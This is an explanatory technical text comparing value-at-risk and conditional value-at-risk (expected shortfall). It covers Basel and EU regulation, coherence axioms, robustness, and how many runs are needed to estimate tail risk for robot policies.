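A week before J.P. Morgan disclosed its loss, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the name that bank regulators use for CVaR. In its 2013 paper, the Committee justified the change mainly on the grounds of tail risk, since expected shortfall accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the threshold. Theorists also objected that VaR can penalise diversification, which violates the coherence axioms of Artzner and colleagues.

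The Committee also changed the tail mass from 1% to 2.5%. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same tail mass, so keeping 1% would have made the requirement stricter. The Committee expected expected shortfall at 2.5% to capture a broadly similar level of risk to VaR at 1%. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, but for other distributions they can be far apart:

| Distribution of losses | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 2.5% |
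|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| Exponential tail, $P(C > x) = 10^{-x/5}$ | 10 | 10.2 |
| Heavy tail, $P(C > x) = 1/x^2$ | 10 | 12.6 |
| Warehouse robot | 10 | 406 |

The Committee wanted the new measure for cases like the warehouse robot. Exactly 1% of the robot's runs bring down a rack, so VaR at 1% still misses them completely, but they make up two fifths of the worst 2.5% of runs.

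The Committee also expected generally more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. Whether the results are less sensitive to outliers depends on how a bank calculates the measures. If it simply sorts 250 daily losses, VaR at 1% is the third-largest loss and doesn't change when the largest one doubles. Expected shortfall at 2.5% averages the worst 6.25 losses, so it includes 16% of the largest one.

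The Basel Committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, also addresses the problems of data and horizon. Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a period going back at least to 2007. The horizon now ranges from 10 days for shares in large companies to 120 days for some credit risks. If a bank has too little data to model a risk and can't offer a stress scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

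The rules still use VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults, with a one-year horizon and a tail mass of 0.1%. If a model is correct, losses should exceed its VaR about once in a thousand years. The Committee accepts that nobody can robustly check such a model against actual losses, and tells banks to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

These standards become binding only when each jurisdiction puts them into its own law, and the largest markets have been slow to do so. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the new market risk requirements apply in the EU from 1 January 2027, after two one-year postponements. The regulation, which the Commission adopted in June 2026, adds temporary relief until the end of 2029. For example, banks may run their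 internal models weekly instead of daily, and those whose requirements would rise may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The relief depends on the European Parliament and the Council not objecting, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). The Commission was still preparing permanent changes in December, when Wilkes (2026) reported on its likely plans in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

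As of June 2026, the Commission expected the UK to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the rules for internal models from 2028. Under the standardised approach, regulators set the risk weights. The US had published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 but had given no clear starting date.

Only banks that use internal models have to calculate expected shortfall themselves. The Commission describes the use of such models under the new rules as very limited worldwide, and *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the temporary relief had done little to encourage their use in Europe. So relatively few banks use their own estimate of expected shortfall to set their capital, more than a decade after the Basel Committee chose the measure.

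### From portfolios to policies

CVaR spread beyond finance by another route, as a quantity that a computer can minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced their minimum formula in 2000 as a way to choose a portfolio. Let $w$ be the shares of money in each asset and $C_i(w)$ the resulting loss in scenario $i$, with $n$ equally likely scenarios. The portfolio with the lowest CVaR solves

$$\min_{w,\,x,\,u}\; x + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i \ge C_i(w) - x,\quad u_i \ge 0.$$

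At the solution, each $u_i$ equals the amount by which the loss exceeds $x$. A portfolio's loss is a weighted sum of the losses on its assets, so with ordinary limits on each asset's share, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve for many thousands of scenarios. Minimising VaR is much harder because it also requires choosing which scenarios to leave in the tail. With 1,000 scenarios and a tail mass of 5%, there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose the 50 tail scenarios.

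The formula also works for losses that are not financial. In operations research, $w$ can be a delivery plan and each scenario a possible pattern of demand. In engineering, $w$ can be the dimensions of a component. In machine learning, $w$ stands for the parameters of a model, and the scenarios are training examples or runs of a policy. The program is then usually no longer linear, but training can still reduce the same objective step by step. In 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* applied CVaR to policies that act over many steps, and in 2017 Majumdar and Pavone examined risk measures for robots.

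Someone evaluating a policy can often run it 100,000 times in a simulator, with new starting conditions each time. This is a large advantage over a bank, which has only one history of market prices, with about 250 trading days a year. But if the simulator makes wet floors less slippery than they really are, the estimated CVaR will be wrong, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting it. The Basel Committee's factor of 3 was partly an allowance for similar errors in banks' models.

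A bank also measures its losses and its capital in the same currency, so an expected shortfall of \$50 million translates directly into an amount to set aside. A policy's loss has no natural unit, so in the warehouse example someone had to decide that a fallen rack is as bad as 100 damaged parcels. That ratio has a large effect on the robot's CVaR. Money set aside beforehand can compensate a worker injured by the rack, but it can't undo the injury.

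## Choosing the measure and the tail mass

A higher price for a fallen rack raises the warehouse robot's CVaR at a tail mass of 5% but leaves its VaR unchanged. This is a strong reason to choose CVaR when some failures are much worse than others, because a VaR limit gives a manufacturer no incentive to make the worst 5% of runs less severe. But VaR has its own advantages, and CVaR with a badly chosen tail mass is no better than the mean at exposing rare disasters.

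### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. They call a measure $\rho$ coherent if it meets these conditions for any losses $C$ and $C'$:

- Monotonicity: if $C$ is never larger than $C'$, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(C')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(C + k) = \rho(C) + k$ for any constant $k$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(bC) = b\,\rho(C)$ for any $b \ge 0$.
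- Subadditivity: $\rho(C + C') \le \rho(C) + \rho(C')$.

CVaR has all four properties, and VaR lacks only subadditivity.

A measure used to judge a policy must be monotonic. The mean plus a multiple of the variance, a popular measure in robotics, is not. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimised this measure would choose the second controller because its costs vary less.

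Translation invariance and positive homogeneity mostly ensure that the measure handles fixed costs and changes of unit consistently. Adding $2 of electricity to every run raises the measure by exactly $2. Converting dollars to cents multiplies both the measure and the limit by 100, so the same policies pass.

Subadditivity matters when someone adds up losses, for instance across a fleet. Suppose two robots each fail with probability 4%, independently of each other, and each failure costs 100. At a tail mass of 5%, each robot has a VaR of 0. But at least one of them fails with probability $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$, so their combined loss has a VaR of 100. The CVaR of one robot is $0.04 \times 100 / 0.05 = 80$. For both together, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases where both fail and another 4.84% where one does:

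$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2.$$

This is well below 160, the sum of the two separate values. An inspector who tests robots one at a time and requires a VaR of 0 would approve both, and would even approve ten, although the chance that at least one of the ten fails is about one third.

VaR can even favour the more dangerous fleet. If the two robots run copies of the same network, they may fail in the same situations. In the extreme case they always fail together and lose 200 with probability 4%:

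| | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0 | 80 |
| Two robots, independent failures | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two robots that always fail together | 0 | 160 |

CVaR is subadditive because it is the highest expected loss over a set of allowed changes to the probabilities. For the total loss of two robots, the same change must apply to both. Choosing the worst change for each robot separately gives a total at least as high, equal to the sum of the two CVaRs. So if each of ten robots has a CVaR of at most 80, the CVaR of their total loss is at most 800, however their failures are related.

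Subadditivity is less convincing as an axiom when the parts of a loss can't occur separately. Majumdar and Pavone describe a humanoid robot whose cost has one term for leaning over and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't perform these two subtasks independently, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. They leave open whether to drop subadditivity for such low-level control. If a criterion covers only the total loss of a single robot, and that loss is never combined with any other, the lack of subadditivity does no harm in itself.

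### When VaR is subadditive

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012) defend VaR on this point in *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity*, proving that it is subadditive at sufficiently small tail masses if the losses have heavy tails and a finite mean. The losses may depend on each other, as long as their joint distribution also follows a power law far out in the tail.

For example, if two independent losses each exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, their total exceeds a large $x$ with probability about $2/x^2$, because a very large total nearly always comes from one very large loss. At a tail mass of 0.01%, each loss has a VaR of 100 and the total has a VaR of roughly 140, well below the sum of the separate VaRs, 200. If the losses have an infinite mean, the VaR of the total can exceed that sum, but CVaR is then infinite and can't be used instead.

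The other exception is more important for policies. In an example from the same paper, converted to losses, each of two independent losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 but jumps by 10 with probability 0.9%. At a tail mass of 1%, each has a VaR of 3.1, but their sum has a VaR of 9.8. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, an earlier version of the work, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) mention exchange rates that governments hold fixed until a sudden devaluation, and bonds that pay steadily until they default. They consider such assets uncommon and easy to identify.

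This pattern is common among policies because a well-trained robot completes most runs without loss but occasionally causes a large loss. For the two independent robots above, VaR violates subadditivity at every tail mass from 4% to just under 7.84%, though not at 1%. A policy with several kinds of failure can have a separate range like this for each kind. The defence of VaR is therefore stronger for share prices than for robots.

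Daníelsson and colleagues also give practical reasons why banks have preferred VaR, including that it needs less data and is easier to check against actual losses. Both reasons apply to learned policies too.

### Sensitivity to a single run

VaR is also less sensitive than CVaR to single observations. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, started with 1,000 possible losses of a derivatives portfolio. At a tail mass of 1%, the sample VaR was \$8.9 million and the sample CVaR was \$9.3 million. They then added one more loss and varied its size. The effect on VaR was bounded, while CVaR rose in proportion to the added loss.

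The warehouse robot example shows the same effect. Suppose 1,000 test runs happen to match the robot's true probabilities, so the sample CVaR at 5% is 208. One more run with a fallen rack raises it to about 228. If that rack knocks over several others and the loss is 10,000, the sample CVaR instead rises to about 407. The sample VaR is 10 in all three cases.

Cont and colleagues prove that a weighted average of VaRs over different tail masses can't be both coherent and robust, where robust means that a small change in the distribution of losses changes the estimate only slightly. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss. An arbitrarily small probability of a large enough loss can change such a measure by any amount.

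As a compromise, Cont and colleagues suggest averaging VaR over a range that excludes the most extreme losses. This average is robust but not coherent. For the warehouse robot, VaR averaged over tail masses from 1% to 5% is 10, because the excluded 1% contains every fallen rack.

A safety criterion should not have this kind of robustness. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical notion is unsuitable for measuring risk, and propose an index that grades measures by their degree of robustness instead. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that CVaR was meant to remedy VaR's insensitivity to risk. Robustness helps if an extreme value may be a recording error, but someone evaluating robots can often check the video or the logs, and the run belongs in the estimate if the rack really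 fell.

VaR also tends to lose its robustness once someone optimises for it. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that firms have an incentive to do well on whichever measure a regulator chooses. In several typical problems, they find that a small error in the model can greatly increase the actual VaR of positions chosen to minimise VaR, while positions chosen to minimise CVaR are generally robust.

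For example, a policy optimised for VaR at 5% might lose nothing in 95.1% of runs and 1 million in the other 4.9%. Its VaR is 0, but if the true failure rate is 5.1%, its VaR is 1 million. CVaR is 980,000 in the first case and 1 million in the second, so it is high in both. If the policy will be trained on the criterion, this objection to VaR matters more than CVaR's sensitivity to single runs.

### Losses without an exact scale

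The best argument for VaR as a safety criterion is that it requires only a ranking of outcomes by severity. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) describes a property that Chambers used in 2009 to characterise quantiles. Rescaling all losses with a continuous, strictly increasing function rescales the quantile by the same function. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (2023) proves a related result, that quantiles are essentially the only measures compatible with all such rescalings. Two people who disagree about how large a loss to assign to a fallen rack will therefore agree on whether a policy meets a VaR limit, as long as they agree on which outcomes are worse than the limit.

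The exact loss scale can decide which policy CVaR ranks as safer. Suppose one policy brings down a rack in 1% of runs, and another never does but injures a worker in 0.1% of runs. If a fallen rack counts as a loss of 1,000, then at a tail mass of 5% the first policy has a CVaR of 200, and the second has a CVaR of 2% of the loss the operator assigns to an injury. The second is worse if an injury counts for more than ten fallen racks. Many people would refuse to name such a ratio, but CVaR can't rank the two policies without one.

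If only one kind of failure matters and it either happens or doesn't, there is no severity to measure. Majumdar and Pavone accept that a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold, which is a VaR limit, suits yes-or-no events such as collisions, but they object to it where losses vary in size.

For those cases they argue for coherent measures. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit enough money to cover the damage their robots may do, and they measure risk by the size of the deposit. They ask that a measure satisfy the four axioms of coherence and two more. The risks of two losses that always rise and fall together should add up exactly, and the risk of a loss should depend only on its distribution.

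They also give an example of how badly VaR can go wrong even when subadditivity plays no part. One option costs 1 with probability 40%, 2 with probability 40% and 3 with probability 20%. The other costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. At a tail mass of 30%, the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR accepts a 20% chance of losing 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second.

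The argument assumes that all costs are monetary, so a deposit can cover them and it makes sense to add the costs of different robots. If the loss includes injuries, which no deposit can undo, the axioms lose part of their justification. The mean, the worst possible loss, and any weighted average of CVaRs at different tail masses also satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms don't determine which measure or tail mass to use.

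### When CVaR reduces to the mean

A tail mass of 5% is a common choice, but for a reliable policy it can make CVaR redundant. Suppose losses are never negative and occur in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The probability of no loss is then at least $1-\alpha$, so VaR is 0 and the expected excess over VaR is simply the mean loss. Since CVaR is VaR plus this excess divided by $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

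Suppose the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a policy's runs contains every run with a loss, with harmless runs making up the rest. Among such policies, CVaR gives the same ranking as the mean, and a CVaR limit of $d$ is equivalent to a limit of $\alpha d$ on the mean.

Suppose policy A loses 100 in 4% of runs and policy B loses 10,000 in 0.04% of runs. Both have a mean loss of 4:

| Tail mass | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
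|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 |
| 0.04% | 100 | 10,000 |

An operator who replaced the mean with CVaR at 5% in order to detect policy B's rare disasters would gain nothing.

Bourigault and colleagues prove a more general version for returns. Converted to losses, it says that if the smallest possible loss is $b$ and a run exceeds it with probability below $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C] - (1-\alpha)\,b}{\alpha}.$$

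A fixed cost per run, such as electricity, therefore doesn't change the ranking. This case also arose in practice, in language-model workflows that answered questions about financial reports. The best way to divide up test queries there was typically the same for estimating CVaR as for estimating the mean.

Training can lower a policy's failure rate from above the tail mass to below it. With a tail mass of 5%, this happens if the policy fails in 10% of runs at first and in 2% after training.

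A very small tail mass $\alpha$, by contrast, can hide large differences in how often policies fail. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, Shapiro and Li calculate that CVaR equals $p/\alpha$ until the probability of failure $p$ reaches $\alpha$, and then stays at 1. With a tail mass of 0.1%, a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs therefore has the same CVaR as one that fails in half of them.

The most useful tail mass is usually larger than the probability of a severe failure but smaller than the probability of any loss, which for the warehouse robot means between 1% and 6%. CVaR then includes every fallen rack but only some of the damaged parcels, and it includes fewer parcels as the tail mass approaches 1%.

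An operator who already has a VaR limit may want a CVaR limit of the same size and similar strictness. This requires a larger tail mass, as in the Basel Committee's change from 1% to 2.5%. Li and Wang proposed a measure called PELVE, the factor by which the tail mass must grow for CVaR to equal the old VaR, and *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) studies it. Starting from 1%, PELVE is about 2.6 for a normal distribution, 2.7 for the exponential tail used earlier and 4 for the $1/x^2$ tail. A factor larger than PELVE makes the new requirement looser than the old one, as *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* (2025) points out for insurers' reserves.

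No such factor exists if VaR is below the mean loss, because CVaR is always at least the mean loss. The warehouse robot's VaR at 1% is 10 and its mean loss is 10.5, so its CVaR is above 10 at every tail mass.

### One-in-a-million catastrophes

Suppose the warehouse robot also has a one-in-a-million chance per run of starting a fire with loss $S$. At a tail mass of 5%, this adds about $10^{-6} \times S / 0.05$ to its CVaR, or 20 for every million of loss. The table shows the approximate increase in each measure:

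| Loss from a fire | Mean | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 1 million |

Without the fire, CVaR is 208 at a tail mass of 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. A fire as bad as 1,000 fallen racks raises the 5% CVaR by only about a tenth. Raising the probability of a fallen rack from 1% to 1.1% would have the same effect, so training to reduce this CVaR could produce a policy that risks a fire in return for slightly fewer fallen racks. Yet an operator with a million independent runs a year would have a 63% chance of at least one fire each year.

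The table also shows that when people can't agree on the price of a loss, the price chosen can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose the fire would kill someone and the limit on CVaR at 5% is 250. If the operator values the death at 1 million, the robot passes with a CVaR of 228. At 10 million, it fails with about 408. Either value is hard to defend, and calling the loss infinite doesn't help, because every policy that could kill someone would then have an infinite CVaR, whether the probability was one in ten or one in a billion.

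It is better to leave such outcomes out of the loss and limit their probability directly, for example to one death in 100 million runs. Nobody can verify such a limit with an ordinary number of test runs, but setting one makes explicit how much risk the operator will accept.

### Setting the criterion

A CVaR limit also limits how often severe losses can occur. Suppose losses are never negative, CVaR is at most $d$, and $s$ is some severity above $d$. Losses of at least $s$ must have a probability below $\alpha$, since otherwise they would fill the whole tail and CVaR would be at least $s$. They therefore all lie within the tail and contribute at least $s\,P(C \ge s)/\alpha$ to its average. This contribution can't exceed $d$, so

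$$P(C \ge s) \le \frac{\alpha d}{s}.$$

With this inequality, an operator can set a criterion in four steps:

1. Fix the loss scale before testing. This includes deciding what counts as one run and how bad each outcome is compared with the others. Outcomes that nobody can price get separate limits on their probability. If all that matters is whether a loss exceeds some threshold, a VaR limit is enough, and its tail mass is the tolerated failure rate.
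2. Choose the severity $s$ that must not pass unseen, and the highest acceptable probability $p$ of a loss at least that large.
3. Choose a tail mass $\alpha$ above $p$ and, if possible, below the probability of any loss at all. The number of affordable runs also limits how small it can be.
4. Set the limit to $d = ps/\alpha$. By the inequality, any policy that meets it has a loss of at least $s$ with probability at most $p$.

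Suppose the warehouse operator accepts at most one fallen rack in 1,000 runs, so $s$ is 1,000 and $p$ is 0.1%. With a tail mass of 1%, the limit is 100. The present robot has a CVaR of 1,000 and fails. An improved robot that brings down a rack in 0.05% of runs but still damages a parcel in 5% has a CVaR of $(0.0005 \times 1{,}000 + 0.0095 \times 10)/0.01 = 59.5$ and passes.

At a tail mass of 5%, the corresponding limit would be 20. The improved robot would barely pass with a CVaR of 19.9, half of it from damaged parcels. The smaller tail mass is better here because its result depends mainly on the racks, but it puts only ten of every 1,000 test runs in the tail, instead of 50.

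## Why estimating the tail takes so many runs

A small test can make a policy look far safer than it is. The warehouse robot has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of bringing down no rack in 100 runs. In that case the five worst losses are at most 10 each, so the sample CVaR at a tail mass of 5% is at most 10, while the true value is 208.

### From 100 runs to 9,000

The number of fallen racks almost completely determines the estimate from 100 runs:

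| Fallen racks in 100 runs | Probability | Sample CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | at most 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 200 to 208 |
| 2 | 18% | 400 to 406 |
| 3 or more | 8% | at least 600 |

Two evaluators who test the same robot 100 times each can easily get estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

The number of runs needed for a useful estimate follows from the expression of CVaR as VaR plus the average excess divided by $\alpha$. In a large sample the robot's sample VaR is almost certainly 10, and each fallen rack exceeds it by 990. With $K$ fallen racks in $n$ runs, the sample CVaR is therefore

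$$10 + \frac{990\,K}{0.05\,n} = 10 + 19{,}800\,\frac{K}{n}.$$

Only the share $K/n$ is random. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/n}$, or about $0.0995/\sqrt{n}$, so the standard error of the sample CVaR is about $1{,}970/\sqrt{n}$. To reduce this to 20.8, which is 10% of the true CVaR, the evaluator needs $(1{,}970/20.8)^2$ runs, or about 9,000. At five minutes per run, this takes about a month of continuous testing.

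About 90 racks fall in 9,000 runs. A random count of this size is typically off by its square root, here about 9.5, or roughly 10%. As a rule of thumb, an estimate with a 10% error requires about 100 examples of whichever failure dominates the tail. Using a criterion based on the robot's mean loss would take about as many runs, because falls are rare and dominate the mean too.

A safer policy takes even more runs to measure. The improved robot from the previous section brings down a rack in only 0.05% of runs, so reaching a standard error of 10% at a tail mass of 1% would take about 138,000 runs.

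### What determines the error

For losses that vary smoothly, there is a general formula for the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its standard error. The formulas hold approximately when the sample is large. For VaR it is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n f^2},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the loss at VaR, or the probability per unit of loss. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, trace the formula to a 1972 textbook by Kendall and Stuart.

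The numerator is the typical sampling error in the fraction of runs with losses above the true VaR. On average this fraction is $\alpha$, but in any one sample it is typically off by $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. The sample VaR is set so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled losses lie above it, so it must differ from the true VaR by enough to offset this error. Moving the threshold by one unit of loss changes the fraction by about $f$, so the error in the sample VaR is about the error in the fraction divided by $f$. If losses near VaR are sparse, $f$ is small and the error in the estimate is large.

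For CVaR the formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{V + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the losses within the tail. Manistre and Hancock (2005) derived it in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, using the actuaries' name for CVaR, conditional tail expectation.

A short derivation starts from the minimum formula for CVaR. Near a minimum, a small error in the location hardly changes the value, so using the sample VaR instead of the true one makes little difference. The sample CVaR is then approximately the true VaR plus the average excess over it, divided by $\alpha$. A run has no excess with probability $1-\alpha$. With probability $\alpha$ it has an excess whose mean is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ and whose variance is $V$. The variance of the excess across all runs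 is therefore

$$\alpha V + \alpha(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2,$$

and dividing by $\alpha^2 n$ gives the formula.

The term with $V$ is the ordinary error of an average over $\alpha n$ runs. The other term arises because the evaluator doesn't know where the tail begins. Manistre and Hancock (2008) explain in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* that estimating CVaR also means estimating VaR, and that the uncertainty about VaR carries over to the CVaR estimate. They still find CVaR easier to work with, because the formula for the variance of its estimate doesn't contain the density $f$, which is hard to estimate far out in the tail.

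The factor $\alpha n$ in the denominator is the expected number of runs in the tail. *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* credits Chen (2008) with calling it the effective sample size for CVaR. Runs outside the tail only help show where the tail begins. A test with 1,000 runs and a tail mass of 1% therefore has an effective sample size of ten.

An evaluator who doesn't know $V$, VaR or CVaR has to put sample values into the formula, which can badly understate the standard error. Suppose 100 runs of the warehouse robot include six damaged parcels and no fallen rack. At a tail mass of 5%, the sample VaR and the sample CVaR are both 10 and no loss exceeds them, so the estimated standard error is zero. Confidence bounds that hold for any sample size avoid this problem, but they are wider.

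The formula for VaR doesn't apply to the warehouse robot because its loss takes only three values and so has no density. The robot's sample VaR at 5% is wrongly 0 in 44% of tests with 100 runs and in about 10% of tests with 1,000. With 9,000 runs it is almost always 10, the correct value, but the sample CVaR still has a standard error of 10%.

### The mean, VaR and CVaR compared

An exponential loss with mean 1 exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. At a tail mass of 1%, its VaR is $\ln 100$, or about 4.61. The excess over any level is again exponential with mean 1, so CVaR is 5.61 and $V$ is 1. The density at VaR is 0.01. Multiplied by $n$, the variances of the three estimates are

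$$\text{mean: } 1, \qquad \text{VaR: } \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 99, \qquad \text{CVaR: } \frac{1 + 0.99 \times 1^2}{0.01} = 199.$$

A comparison of these variances alone makes the tail look harder than it is, because VaR and CVaR are also larger than the mean. For a standard error of 5% of the true value, the evaluator needs $1/0.05^2 = 400$ runs for the mean, about 1,900 for VaR and about 2,500 for CVaR. The same calculation for other tail masses gives:

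| Tail mass | Runs for VaR | Runs for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 680 | 700 |
| 5% | 850 | 980 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 8,400 | 12,800 |

Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about five times as many runs for CVaR, rather than ten, because CVaR rises to 7.9 while the spread of losses beyond VaR stays the same. This smaller increase depends on the exponential shape of the loss distribution. If the chance of a loss above $x$ falls like a power of $x$, the spread beyond VaR grows in proportion to VaR, and cutting the tail probability to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs.

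### Heavy tails

With a heavy tail, CVaR needs far more runs than VaR. The table shows how many it takes to reach a standard error of 5% at a tail mass of 1%, according to the same large-sample formulas:

| Distribution of losses | Runs for VaR | Runs for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Exponential | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| $P(C > x) = 1/x^4$ | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| $P(C > x) = 1/x^3$ | 4,400 | 17,700 |
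| $P(C > x) = 1/x^{2.5}$ | 6,300 | 38,300 |
| $P(C > x) = 1/x^2$ | 9,900 | none (infinite variance) |

Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, derive a general result for losses whose chance of exceeding $x$ falls like $1/x^a$, with $a$ above 2. When VaR and CVaR use the same small tail probability, the squared relative error of CVaR is $2(a-1)/(a-2)$ times that of VaR. This ratio is always above 2, equals 4 at $a = 3$, and grows without limit as $a$ approaches 2.

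When $a$ is 2 or less, the loss has infinite variance and the formula for the error of the sample CVaR no longer applies. CVaR is still finite as long as $a$ is above 1, and the sample CVaR still approaches it, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $n$ losses is roughly $n^{1/a}$ and has weight $1/(\alpha n)$ in the sample CVaR, so this one run contributes about $n^{1/a - 1}/\alpha$. For $a = 1.5$, its contribution shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, and so does the error of the whole estimate. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as many runs, instead of 100 times as many. The error of the sample VaR still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the sample VaR doesn't depend on how large the largest losses are.

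Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010), in *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses*, show that the usual normal approximation for the sample CVaR requires a finite variance. They also simulated losses with $a = 1.5$ and $a = 1.33$ in samples of up to 20,000, and the sample CVaR was too low. This is typical of such distributions, because much of the true CVaR comes from enormous losses so rare that most samples don't contain one.

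Infinite variance is hard to detect from data, because every finite sample has a finite variance. A cap on the loss guarantees that the true variance is finite too. For example, the loss cannot exceed 1,000 if an episode has at most 1,000 steps and each adds at most 1. But if losses follow a heavy tail up to the cap, a sample with no losses near the cap is no more reliable than it would be if there were no cap.

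### Why the sample CVaR is too low on average

The sample CVaR has a tendency to understate the true value even when the variance is finite. Let $g(x)$ be the total in the minimum formula for CVaR, and let $\hat g(x)$ be its sample version, which replaces the expected excess over $x$ with the average excess in the $n$ runs. For every fixed $x$, the expectation of $\hat g(x)$ is $g(x)$. It follows that

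$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_x \hat g(x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(x)\big] = \min_x g(x) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

The inequality holds because choosing the best $x$ separately for each sample never gives a higher result than fixing one $x$ in advance for all samples.

This bias is usually small. For 1,000 exponential losses at a tail mass of 1%, the sample CVaR is on average 0.9% too low, while its standard error is 8% of the true value. Manistre and Hancock also report from practical experience that the bias is usually much smaller than the sampling error. For 100 runs of the warehouse robot at 5%, the estimate averages about 207, and the true value is 208. Only 26% of such tests include the two fallen racks needed to push the estimate above 208, so most evaluators get one that isn't too high. A few tests give 600 or more, which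 brings the average close to the true value.

The bias is large when the tail contains only one or two runs. At a tail mass of 1%, the sample CVaR of 100 runs is the largest loss observed. For the warehouse robot, this is 1,000 with probability 63% and almost always 10 otherwise, so the average estimate is about 638. The true CVaR is 1,000, which is also the largest possible loss, so no sample can give an overestimate that offsets the low ones.

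The proof requires the fractional formula for the sample CVaR. Rounding $\alpha n$ down to a whole number, as some software does, leaves out the mildest part of the tail and can reverse the bias. With 300 losses, a tail mass of 2.5% and a $1/x^3$ tail, the average of the 7.5 largest losses is about 1.5% too low in expectation, but the average of the 7 largest is about 0.7% too high.

The sample VaR can be biased in either direction, depending on which loss the evaluator uses as the estimate. With 300 losses from the same distribution and a tail mass of 1%, the fourth-largest loss averages about 3.5% below the true VaR and the third-largest about 8.5% above it.

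### Simulations of typical sample sizes

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) concluded in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* that CVaR needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. According to Dowd and Cotter's summary, they derived formulas for the large-sample errors and then simulated losses from stable distributions, for which the sum of independent losses has the same shape as the individual losses. The normal distribution is the only member of this family with finite variance. The two estimates were about equally precise for moderate tails, but CVaR became much less precise than VaR as the tails grew heavier. This agrees with the theory, since the sample CVaR converges more slowly than usual for the heavier-tailed members of the family. Yamai and Yoshiba still rated CVaR above VaR on tail risk, subadditivity and consistency with expected utility, and below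 it only on the stability of the estimate.

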